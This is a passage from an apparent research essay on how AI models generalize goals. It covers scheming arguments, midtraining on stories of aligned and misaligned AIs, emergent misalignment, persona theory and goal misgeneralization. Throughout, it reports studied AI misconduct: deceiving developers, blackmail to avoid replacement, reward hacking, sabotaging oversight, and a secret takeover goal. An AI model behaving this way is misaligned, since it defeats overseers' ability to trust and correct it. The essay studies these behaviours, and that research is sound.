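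Critics replied in the discussion beneath the essay that a counting argument should weight each solution by its probability. If simple solutions are more probable than complicated ones, weighted counting correctly predicts that networks learn to add. It can still predict bad goals, because a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever it wanted. This reply keeps the form of the argument, but the conclusion now depends on how strongly training favours honest goals over scheming ones, which nobody has measured.

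The figure of 0.1% has the same problem. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't give a reason to think it very rare. Belrose and Pope briefly offer a few such reasons. One is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. This is relevant but weak support for such a small number.

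The essay's evidence that networks generalize includes their performance on new sums, which were the same kind of problem as the old ones. For tests that look different from the training data, Belrose and Pope rely on a finding by John Miller and colleagues that a model's performance on its training data predicts its test performance very well. Yet two of the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained scored almost the same on natural images, while one scored more than twice as high as the other on renditions. The scores on natural images did not predict this gap, which came from what the training data contained.

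Belrose and Pope acknowledge that their view of goals leaves open which of the behaviours in the training data will dominate in out-of-distribution situations. A defender of the coverage argument could disagree with them only on that question and accept everything else they say about goals.

### Human values in the training text

A broader version of the view is that it would be easy to instill human values in general in an AI. Belrose and Pope argued this in an earlier essay, and *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes and disputes their claim. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, and says he is much more pessimistic. Others add that values are simpler than skills, and that the reward models developers use to score outputs are often far smaller than the models they help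 to train. This is one side of a wider dispute over whether alignment or capability generalizes further.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues more cautiously that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had largely solved the problem of specifying what people value. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, used to stress how hard this would be. For example, a machine told to get your mother out of a burning building might throw her out of it, because the instruction left out everything else you care about. But when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, GPT-4 gave roughly the answer an ordinary person would, and it followed the intent of instructions rather than their literal wording. Barnett adds that this doesn't show that GPT-4 cares about human values.

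Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Barnett quotes, accepts that an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, but says that "the hard bit is in making it care". *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* illustrates the point with birth control. The people who invented it understood reproduction well but wanted something else. By analogy, a model could easily predict what people want, and want much the same things under its training conditions, yet want different things when conditions change.

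Domain contamination provides evidence for and against this view. Training on web data made CLIP far more robust than models trained on ImageNet alone, and if the web already covers most of what users will ask, they may rarely give a deployed model anything wholly new. Broad pretraining also helps models learn more from later training. CLIP models trained on more natural images learned renditions from fewer examples, and refusal training carried over to most of the languages that Neuwinger and colleagues had left out of it. Both results are what one would expect if post-training mainly connects behaviour to concepts learned in pretraining.

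But CLIP was robust only on the kinds of images its web training data covered, and web text about human values mostly describes and judges conduct. A model may have been trained on a thousand discussions of embezzlement without any training in how to act when it controls a company's accounts. The web also contains novels about murderous computers and technical papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. If a model learns how to behave in a situation from text about it, some of what it learns about how to act as an AI comes from text about AIs that misbehave.

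### Training on documents about AI

The worry that such text makes models behave accordingly is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of it in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. The second stage is a form of midtraining, which comes between the bulk of pretraining and post-training. The models' training data differed only in its text about AI.

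The first model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the second, the team removed text about AI and about sinister non-human characters, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents the AI takes the misaligned option, such as deceiving its developers or seizing power, and in the other's it declines.

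To test the models, the team wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI in such a situation and offered two actions. One, for example, asks whether an AI designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents grew out of 2,671 of these questions, which drew on articles about AI safety. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

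| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web data as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Web data with AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web data plus misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Web data plus aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model picking at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. The models trained on ordinary web data or stories of misaligned AIs came close to this, so the rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret, and it disappeared on the textbook questions. But the model that scored 9% had a strong and consistent preference for the aligned option, and adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

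The fall on article questions, however, comes from a heavily contaminated test. Each article question had on average about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar scenario and made the right choice. The textbook questions have no matching documents, but, as with the 2023 CLIP test, they are clean only in that sense. They belong to the same domain of short, fictional dilemmas about AI risk, in a multiple-choice format that all four models had practised during midtraining. The result shows good transfer to new items within that domain.

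The difference survived post-training on 2.15 million conversations followed by training on preferred answers. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read the aligned documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary web data. This fits earlier work by Ji and colleagues, which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites as evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour but leaves pretrained behaviour far more intact. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout pretraining (15.2% bad choices after post-training, compared with 13.2%), which would make the method easy to adopt. The method lowered the average score on standard capability tests by two to four points.

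Tice and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that after post-training the model pretrained on text about misaligned AIs behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary web data. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They acknowledge that the models were too weak for long tasks or tool use and that post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They also note that its safety data concerned harmful user requests rather than an AI's own misconduct, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well targeted post-training would have done.

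### A larger model and harder tests

OpenAI was able to remove some of these limits in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The paper describes a replication on a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. After standard pretraining, the team made three versions of the model. One trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number about misaligned AIs, and the third skipped this step. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

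On Tice and colleagues' questions, the version trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. Every version scored much higher than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps narrowed further on the textbook questions.

The team then ran seven chat tests, which included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The version trained on documents about aligned AIs and the version trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored about the same on five of the tests. The first behaved better in the blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the version trained on neither set, so the team suggested that training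 on any documents about AI alignment, whether the AIs in them are aligned or misaligned, may make the subject more salient to a model.

The agentic tests either gave the models opportunities to break rules covertly or set coding problems so constrained that the models could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three versions did not differ significantly. The version trained on aligned documents scored best on tests of collusion between agents and of falsifying logs, and worst on a test that involved checking a long document.

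The pattern seems to closely resemble the image results, with a clear effect in situations similar to the training documents that weakened as situations became less similar. It is an early negative result on one training recipe, and OpenAI presents it that way. The documents were all fictional scenarios, 340 million tokens may have been too few, and training on them earlier might have had a more lasting effect. The team also did not control for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which documents about AI experiments could plausibly increase.

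Earlier insertion may still help. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes training a model toward a written constitution, a list of values for it to hold, from the start of pretraining. This improved adherence to the constitution and changed which values the model prioritized in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. However, both measurements used multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's results are a reason to wait for agentic tests.

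### Knowing a rule and acting on it

None of these experiments separated a model's knowledge of a value from its use of that value. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, did so with an invented world in which the model assigns ships to trade routes. One set of midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. The team then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit called for the same ship, and tested both models on cases where the two called for different ships and following the charter cost more.

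After midtraining on 190 million tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time. After midtraining on profit documents, it chose profit 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with either motive, so the difference came from the midtraining documents. This is good evidence for a modest form of the pretraining view.

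Then the team replaced 164 examples (2% of the total) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. In conversation, the altered charter model could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. A related experiment trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted charter phrases that it could have seen only in midtraining, then picked the most profitable ship anyway.

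The model's behaviour was in one sense unsurprising, because once 2% of the examples rewarded profit over the charter, profit was the only one of the two motives that fitted all of them. Just 164 examples halved the rate at which the profit-trained model chose profit, which gives some support to Wheaton's claim that distinguishing cases correct a model's goal. But this also means that a small error in post-training data can override a lot of good pretraining data, and routine conversation with the model would not reveal the change.

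Describing a rule also raised compliance less than demonstrating it. In another experiment, the midtraining documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the fine-tuning examples covered only five. On the two clauses missing from fine-tuning, the charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two clauses with the same amount of general description. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not reflect practice at the leading companies, because the experiments used a fictional world and far lighter post-training than a commercial developer's.

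The weaker claim, that pretraining gives a model a usable understanding of what people value, holds up in these tests. This understanding makes post-training more efficient and can determine a model's motive when the later examples leave it open. It does not follow that the model will probably act on this understanding in situations that post-training missed, and the evidence so far is against this stronger claim. In OpenAI's agentic tests, what the model had read about AI made no difference to its conduct on average. This result also weighs against the fear that stories about rogue AIs will produce rogue AIs.

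The very low estimates for scheming are harder to judge. A test that gives a model an opening to cheat can catch an ordinary lapse, but a schemer of the kind Wheaton and Belrose and Pope have in mind would recognise many such tests and behave well in them. Their arguments about how training works might still be right, but they rest on reasoning about gradient descent, and the midtraining experiments neither confirm nor refute them.

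## The view that models generalize through a learned character

The pretraining view does not explain why a model that understands good conduct would act on it. One answer is that post-training teaches the model to play a character and act as that character would. If so, good or bad conduct learned in one kind of situation could extend to very different ones, because the model plays the same character in all of them.

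Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest statement of this view. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they credit the underlying ideas to earlier writers. "Persona" is their word for a character. The model has four steps:

1. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by and about real people, fictional characters and machines. Predicting what someone in a story does next requires some representation of what that person believes and wants, so the model learns to simulate a great many characters.
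2. When the text is a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant, the pretrained model is uncertain what kind of character the assistant is. The assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative, and each possibility has some probability.
3. Post-training examples act as evidence. Characters that would probably have given the trained answer gain probability, and the others lose it.
4. The finished assistant behaves largely as the resulting character would, so the way to predict its behaviour in a new situation is to ask what that character would do there.

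The view differs from the coverage argument at the third step. Traits tend to occur together in the people and characters that the training text describes, so evidence about one trait is also evidence about others.

Suppose a model assigns probability to only three characters for the assistant: a conscientious programmer, a careless one and a saboteur. In each training example, a user asks for ordinary code, and the assistant writes code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. Bayes' rule multiplies each character's probability by the chance that this character would write such code, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

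| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing the code | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 95% | 1% | 37% | 1% |
| Careless | 4% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 80% | 31% | 79% |

Suppose a user then asks for help with money, and that the saboteur would give harmful advice half of the time while the other two characters never would. The chance of harmful advice was 0.5% before training. It rises to 16% after one training example and 40% after two, although neither example mentions money. If the users in those examples had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class, all three characters would have written it about equally readily, and the examples would barely change the probability of each character.

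### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. The educational control matters most here, because the model still learned to write insecure code but the code was no longer evidence of bad character.

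Other groups have since reproduced the effect with different data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another model judged between 17% and 35% of the answers misaligned, depending on the model and the kind of advice. After training on sound advice in the same field, the rate never exceeded 0.42%.

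Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same thing with bad advice in eight fields, including car maintenance and mathematics. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

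Two results count against the explanation that fine-tuning only weakens safety training, as harmless fine-tuning did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning on sound advice should weaken it similarly, but had almost no effect on Vetter and colleagues' models. And when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, the model became misaligned to a similar degree.

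Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This tool breaks a model's internal activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable theme. They trained it on pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. Increasing its activity in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned versions suppressed them. Marks and colleagues point out that in pretraining documents the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning strengthened something the model had learned in pretraining.

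Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open models they studied. Increasing a single Gemma 3 27B feature that responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning did. Only about a fifth of the features they picked by hand worked this way. Features picked at random from the same pool did almost nothing, so the themes of the chosen features mattered.

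Not all of the odd results involve malice. *The Persona Selection Model* describes two later experiments by Betley's group. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming for example that the United States has 38 states. Another model learned to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. A list of the situations in the fine-tuning data would not have been enough to predict either result, but someone who knew the films might have predicted the second.

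### Whether good traits spread too

If training on one bad habit can make the whole character worse, training on good habits might improve it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They then used a language model to write realistic conversations that tested each trait in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. In one, a manager asks for an urgent firmware update on 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer proposes a safer way to get the effect, or updates only a few robots that are charging.

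The team then ran reinforcement learning on a model with 95% ordinary training data and 5% trait conversations, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correcting for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

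Another version received trait training only in health conversations. It beat the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task). On one test with impossible coding problems, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain, but the model still did badly.

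The best control kept the trait conversations and changed only the reward, to favour general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. Both models trained on the same conversations, so domain coverage cannot explain the difference.

The gains are probably smaller in ordinary use than the averages suggest. Sixteen of the tests used data from real ChatGPT-style traffic, and on those the average gain was 3.6 points. The trait-trained model also refused more often than the other model, on 23.9% versus 13.2% of the alignment tests' questions and 2.7% versus 1.5% of everyday chats. Refusals do not explain the whole gain, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests among questions that both models answered.

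Trait training may also make good behaviour harder to remove. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model lost 0.08 points on a general misalignment test, while a model from before the reinforcement learning lost 0.36. But the two models differ in both trait training and reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

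### Coverage of traits

A model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful advice about money, though its fine-tuning data contained no such advice. The image models, by contrast, needed to have seen sketches to do well on sketches. Both results can be consistent with domain contamination, because the language model had also learned from pretraining text, which describes how swindlers, saboteurs and honest doctors behave in all sorts of situations. If fine-tuning selects one of these characters, the model already has material on how that character would answer a question about money.

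On this view, training has to cover traits and the ways they combine. A developer would worry less about whether the safety data includes Slovak or tool calls, and more about whether the model has learned a character whose honesty extends to those settings. This could explain why refusal often fails to carry over to new settings. A stock refusal phrase is weak evidence about character, since a kind person and an unhelpful clerk might both use it. An answer that explains why a request is harmful is stronger evidence, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments those answers lasted longer.

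However, testing whether training data covers a trait is much harder than testing whether it covers a style. Researchers could delete the sketches from an image collection, but malice and honesty appear throughout novels, news reports, court records and forum arguments, so a filter that removed every trace of them would leave little text.

Vetter and colleagues tried adding text instead of removing it. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on the same content turned into questions and answers by a language model did. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent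 or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

A defender can reply that a story about a villain teaches the model about villains, whereas an answer in the assistant's own turn teaches it about the assistant. This fits the third step of the argument. But something about the phrasing of machine-written text might cause the effect instead, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer cannot predict how a model will behave just by counting villains in the pretraining data.

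Jagadeesh and colleagues test for deception and reward hacking with tests that look very different from their training conversations, but all of these tests may depend on an underlying tendency toward honesty that the training rewarded. They ask whether such tests are really out of distribution, and treat the shared tendency as part of their hypothesis. That is reasonable, but it lets a defender of the hypothesis decide afterwards which tests share a trait with the training data. The coverage argument had the same weakness with languages.

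A critic commenting on *The Persona Selection Model* makes a related complaint about emergent misalignment. The critic argues that most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean no harm, so the theory could also have explained the models staying harmless after training on insecure code. The critic would rather see surprising predictions made in advance.

In the invented example above, suppose careless programmers are just as likely as saboteurs to write the flawed code, at 80% each. Since careless programmers started out four times as common, the saboteur's probability could never rise above 20%, however many examples the model trained on. One of the essay's authors replied that the flaws in the data are too blatant for ordinary carelessness. The author estimated that about a sixth of the examples insert, unasked, a command that opens a file to every user of the machine.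 The author added that the theory requires only a rise in malicious behaviour compared with the original model, so a rise from 1% to 20% would be enough.

The reply successfully defends the direction of the effect, but the theory does not predict its size. The critic conceded that the bird names are hard to explain away. OpenAI's health experiment also partly meets the demand for predictions, because the team set out to test whether good traits would spread from one domain before they knew the answer.

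Another commenter proposed a more controlled test. Researchers would train a model on invented documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and others about Sam, who likes basketball, Dutch painting and the beach. They would then train the model to like the beach and check whether it also comes to like football or basketball. The researchers would decide how often each set of traits appears, so they could measure how coverage affects the result. Baines and colleagues' documents about fair-minded and profit-seeking dispatchers come close to this design, but each contained one motive instead of several rival bundles of traits.

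### How much the character explains

If a model had one coherent character, its behaviour and its description of itself should agree. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, checked this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow sets of harmful answers. They asked each fine-tuned model 350 questions ten times each and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer. They then gave the model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and asked which one it resembled.

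| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |

The models in the last three rows behaved badly but described themselves as aligned. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative, it picked its own answer 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but 14% if it was harmful.

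These results do not refute the view, because a manipulative character might well lie about itself. But the financial model was also malicious and readily described itself that way, and the theory did not predict which datasets would produce which pattern. Early measurements of the models' activations suggest that harmful behaviour and self-description are stored separately. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different data produce different variants of the misaligned character. Asking a model about its own alignment is therefore an unreliable check for developers.

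Marks and colleagues say that post-training leaves a spread of possible characters rather than a single consistent one, and that the context of a conversation can favour one or another. This makes the theory more realistic but less predictive. If a single character governed everything a model does, we would expect a model that does well on honesty tests to do well on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's tests of its own models suggest that their behaviour is only loosely unified. Across models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between scores on any two alignment tests was 0.107, which is above chance but weak. The largest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with up to about 21% expected by chance.

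There is better evidence that the character exists in some form. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how several models represent many different characters. These representations varied most along a direction that tracks how close each character is to the usual helpful assistant. A similar direction exists in the models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, assistant-like people. This fits the claim that post-training selects from characters already present in the model.

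Researchers also disagree about whether anything besides the character pursues goals. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the language model has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask that it could take off in an unfamiliar situation. At the other extreme, the model resembles an operating system that runs simulations and has no goals, so any goals belong to the characters. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple learned "router" chooses which character to play.

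They give an example of how a router could mislead people without any character lying. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows the results and hides them. Or, whenever the Olympics come up, it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Both versions pass the same tests, but the second contains a switch that might flip on other topics, and studying the usual character would not reveal the switch.

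The evidence counts against both extremes. Given text with no chat formatting, post-trained Claude models mostly continue it as an ordinary pretrained model would, with no sign of hidden goals. One exception comes from a test in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask for a dice calculation if it lands heads or a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text ends just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model behind it usually gave both results about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had affected the user's text, which would not be expected of a pure simulator. This might mean that the language model has itself acquired the assistant's preferences, or only that the assistant's traits affect the lines the model writes for other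 characters.

### Whether reinforcement learning wears the character down

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that characters will account for most goal-directed behaviour. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities that pretraining taught, and a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can easily fit post-training data by reusing that ability. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, so goal-directed behaviour does not need a character. Their intuition, which they did not test with measurements, is that the character view predicted behaviour about as well at the end of 2025 as before, even though post-training had grown a lot that year.

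Some experiments with reinforcement learning fit the view. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, it too became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer, so the model probably drew on a character it already had. But this training rewarded bad answers to ordinary questions, which is quite unlike rewarding an agent for finishing long tasks. When they used real coding tasks that a model could cheat on, the model did not become broadly misaligned, but the cheating spread to related behaviours, including deception and sabotage of oversight.

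One commenter on the essay expects much heavier training to gradually distort the assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the pretraining text, without a hidden agent taking over at any point. For example, honesty might come to mean whatever still lets the model finish its task. If this is right, the character would still shape what the model does, but developers could infer less and less about it from the pretraining text.

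### Situations that no character has faced

On this view, we can predict what a model will do in a new situation by asking what the assistant character would do. This works well when the relevant trait is familiar from the training data. Even if that data contains nothing about a firmware update for 620 warehouse robots, it contains many descriptions of cautious people who refuse to risk something important for the sake of appearances.

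Generalizing through a learned character works less well when the situation calls for a trait that few characters have. Marks and colleagues list several that an AI might need, including being comfortable with shutdown and with having no lasting memory, and being able to cooperate with many copies of itself. Most fictional characters do not want to die. If the theory is right, a model facing shutdown would draw on the closest characters, which may be frightened humans or machines that fight back.

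A small demonstration suggests that models do fill gaps this way. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, in which it warned itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that its goal was making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it very implausible that post-training would have taught it such a goal. Because they supplied the idea of a secret goal, the test is poor evidence that Claude has one, but it illustrates well how a model can take details from familiar stories when post-training has not supplied them.

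Proponents of this view suggest writing the missing characters into the training data, for example in stories about AIs that accept correction gracefully. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude partly serves the same purpose. The midtraining experiments tested a version of this idea, and the benefit shrank as the tests became less similar to the training documents.

A model may have learned no character that closely fits some future tasks. Marks and colleagues mention reading genomic data, interpreting industrial sensors and running hundreds of factories at once. On such tasks, a model might fit its training more easily by learning new goal-directed behaviour than by reusing a simulated person, and the theory would then do little to predict what it does.

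The robot trials of Sun and colleagues are an early warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol refused in text to stab a doll and then stabbed one when it controlled a robot arm. A defender of the character view could say that camera images and movement commands elicit a different character from the one in chat, or that the model plays the same character badly when it has to move an arm. Both explanations are possible, and under either one, a character that is reliable in conversation can still fail in settings where the model has few examples of how such a character acts.

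## Can goals go wrong where skills still work?

CLIP's loss of accuracy on unfamiliar styles was a failure of skill, which limits the damage because a model that can't recognise an object in a sketch can't do much with it. Goal misgeneralization is more dangerous because the model can still act competently, but towards the wrong goal.

Since at least 2016, people had discussed the possibility that an agent could keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations in trained agents. The paper distinguishes this from capability failure, in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. One of its examples of capability failure is a game agent that fails when the contrast of its picture changes. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong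 goal can cause much worse outcomes.

Their formal test compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent took. The first supposes that the agent was pursuing some goal R, and adds up the probability of the path under every possible goal, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand, η(R):

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

One test compares how probable an agent's path is under policies that pursue a goal and under policies that pursue none. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the goal-pursuing policies, it has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness for an agent that reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and 7% for an agent that got stuck when it started from an unfamiliar square. The calculation becomes infeasible in larger worlds, so researchers usually judge by watching what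 the agent does.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of misspecification in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. In goal misgeneralization, the reward can be correct and the agent can still score poorly on it when the situation changes.

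### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents crossed the new levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

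To test whether the agent was instead heading for the wall, the researchers built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it kept going right. The agent's critic, a separate component that estimates expected reward and guides learning, gave its highest estimates when the agent stood beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Instead of learning to seek the coin, the component that chooses actions had therefore learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

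This kind of failure can be hard to see in a success rate. In a later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline that only moved or jumped to the right, at random, collected it in 55.5%. An agent that runs through a level bumps into many coins by accident, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

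Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and a larger share reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure. When they instead spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

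### Familiar parts without a distinguishing case

Only the coin's position was new in the test levels. The agent had met the platforms, enemies, walls and coins many times, so a researcher who checked its training data for domain contamination would conclude that it covered the test, and for skills that would be correct. But training contained no distinguishing case, a level where getting the coin and going right required different moves. By contrast, the agent that Shah and colleagues trained never saw a coin in the left four-fifths of a level during training, yet it collected coins there because its training levels separated the two goals.

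An agent may learn the wrong goal even when a few training cases distinguish it from the right one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese moved, the agent still went to the corner. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, so going to the corner didn't always work. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

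Sometimes the training data doesn't determine which goal is correct. The team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This counts as a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training didn't distinguish between the two.

A rival goal can also be a step toward the intended one. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

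Language models may get rival goals of this kind from pretraining. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of a language model agent in small grid worlds. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door, but a useless key also systematically influenced its behaviour. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the web data that gives a model its skills can also give it goals that compete with the user's.

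### How rare is too rare

Wheaton's argument that scheming is unlikely relies on diverse training data containing distinguishing cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how common they need to be. They call each situation a level, θ, and measure how far an agent's policy π falls short of the best possible policy on that level. This shortfall is the regret:

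G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

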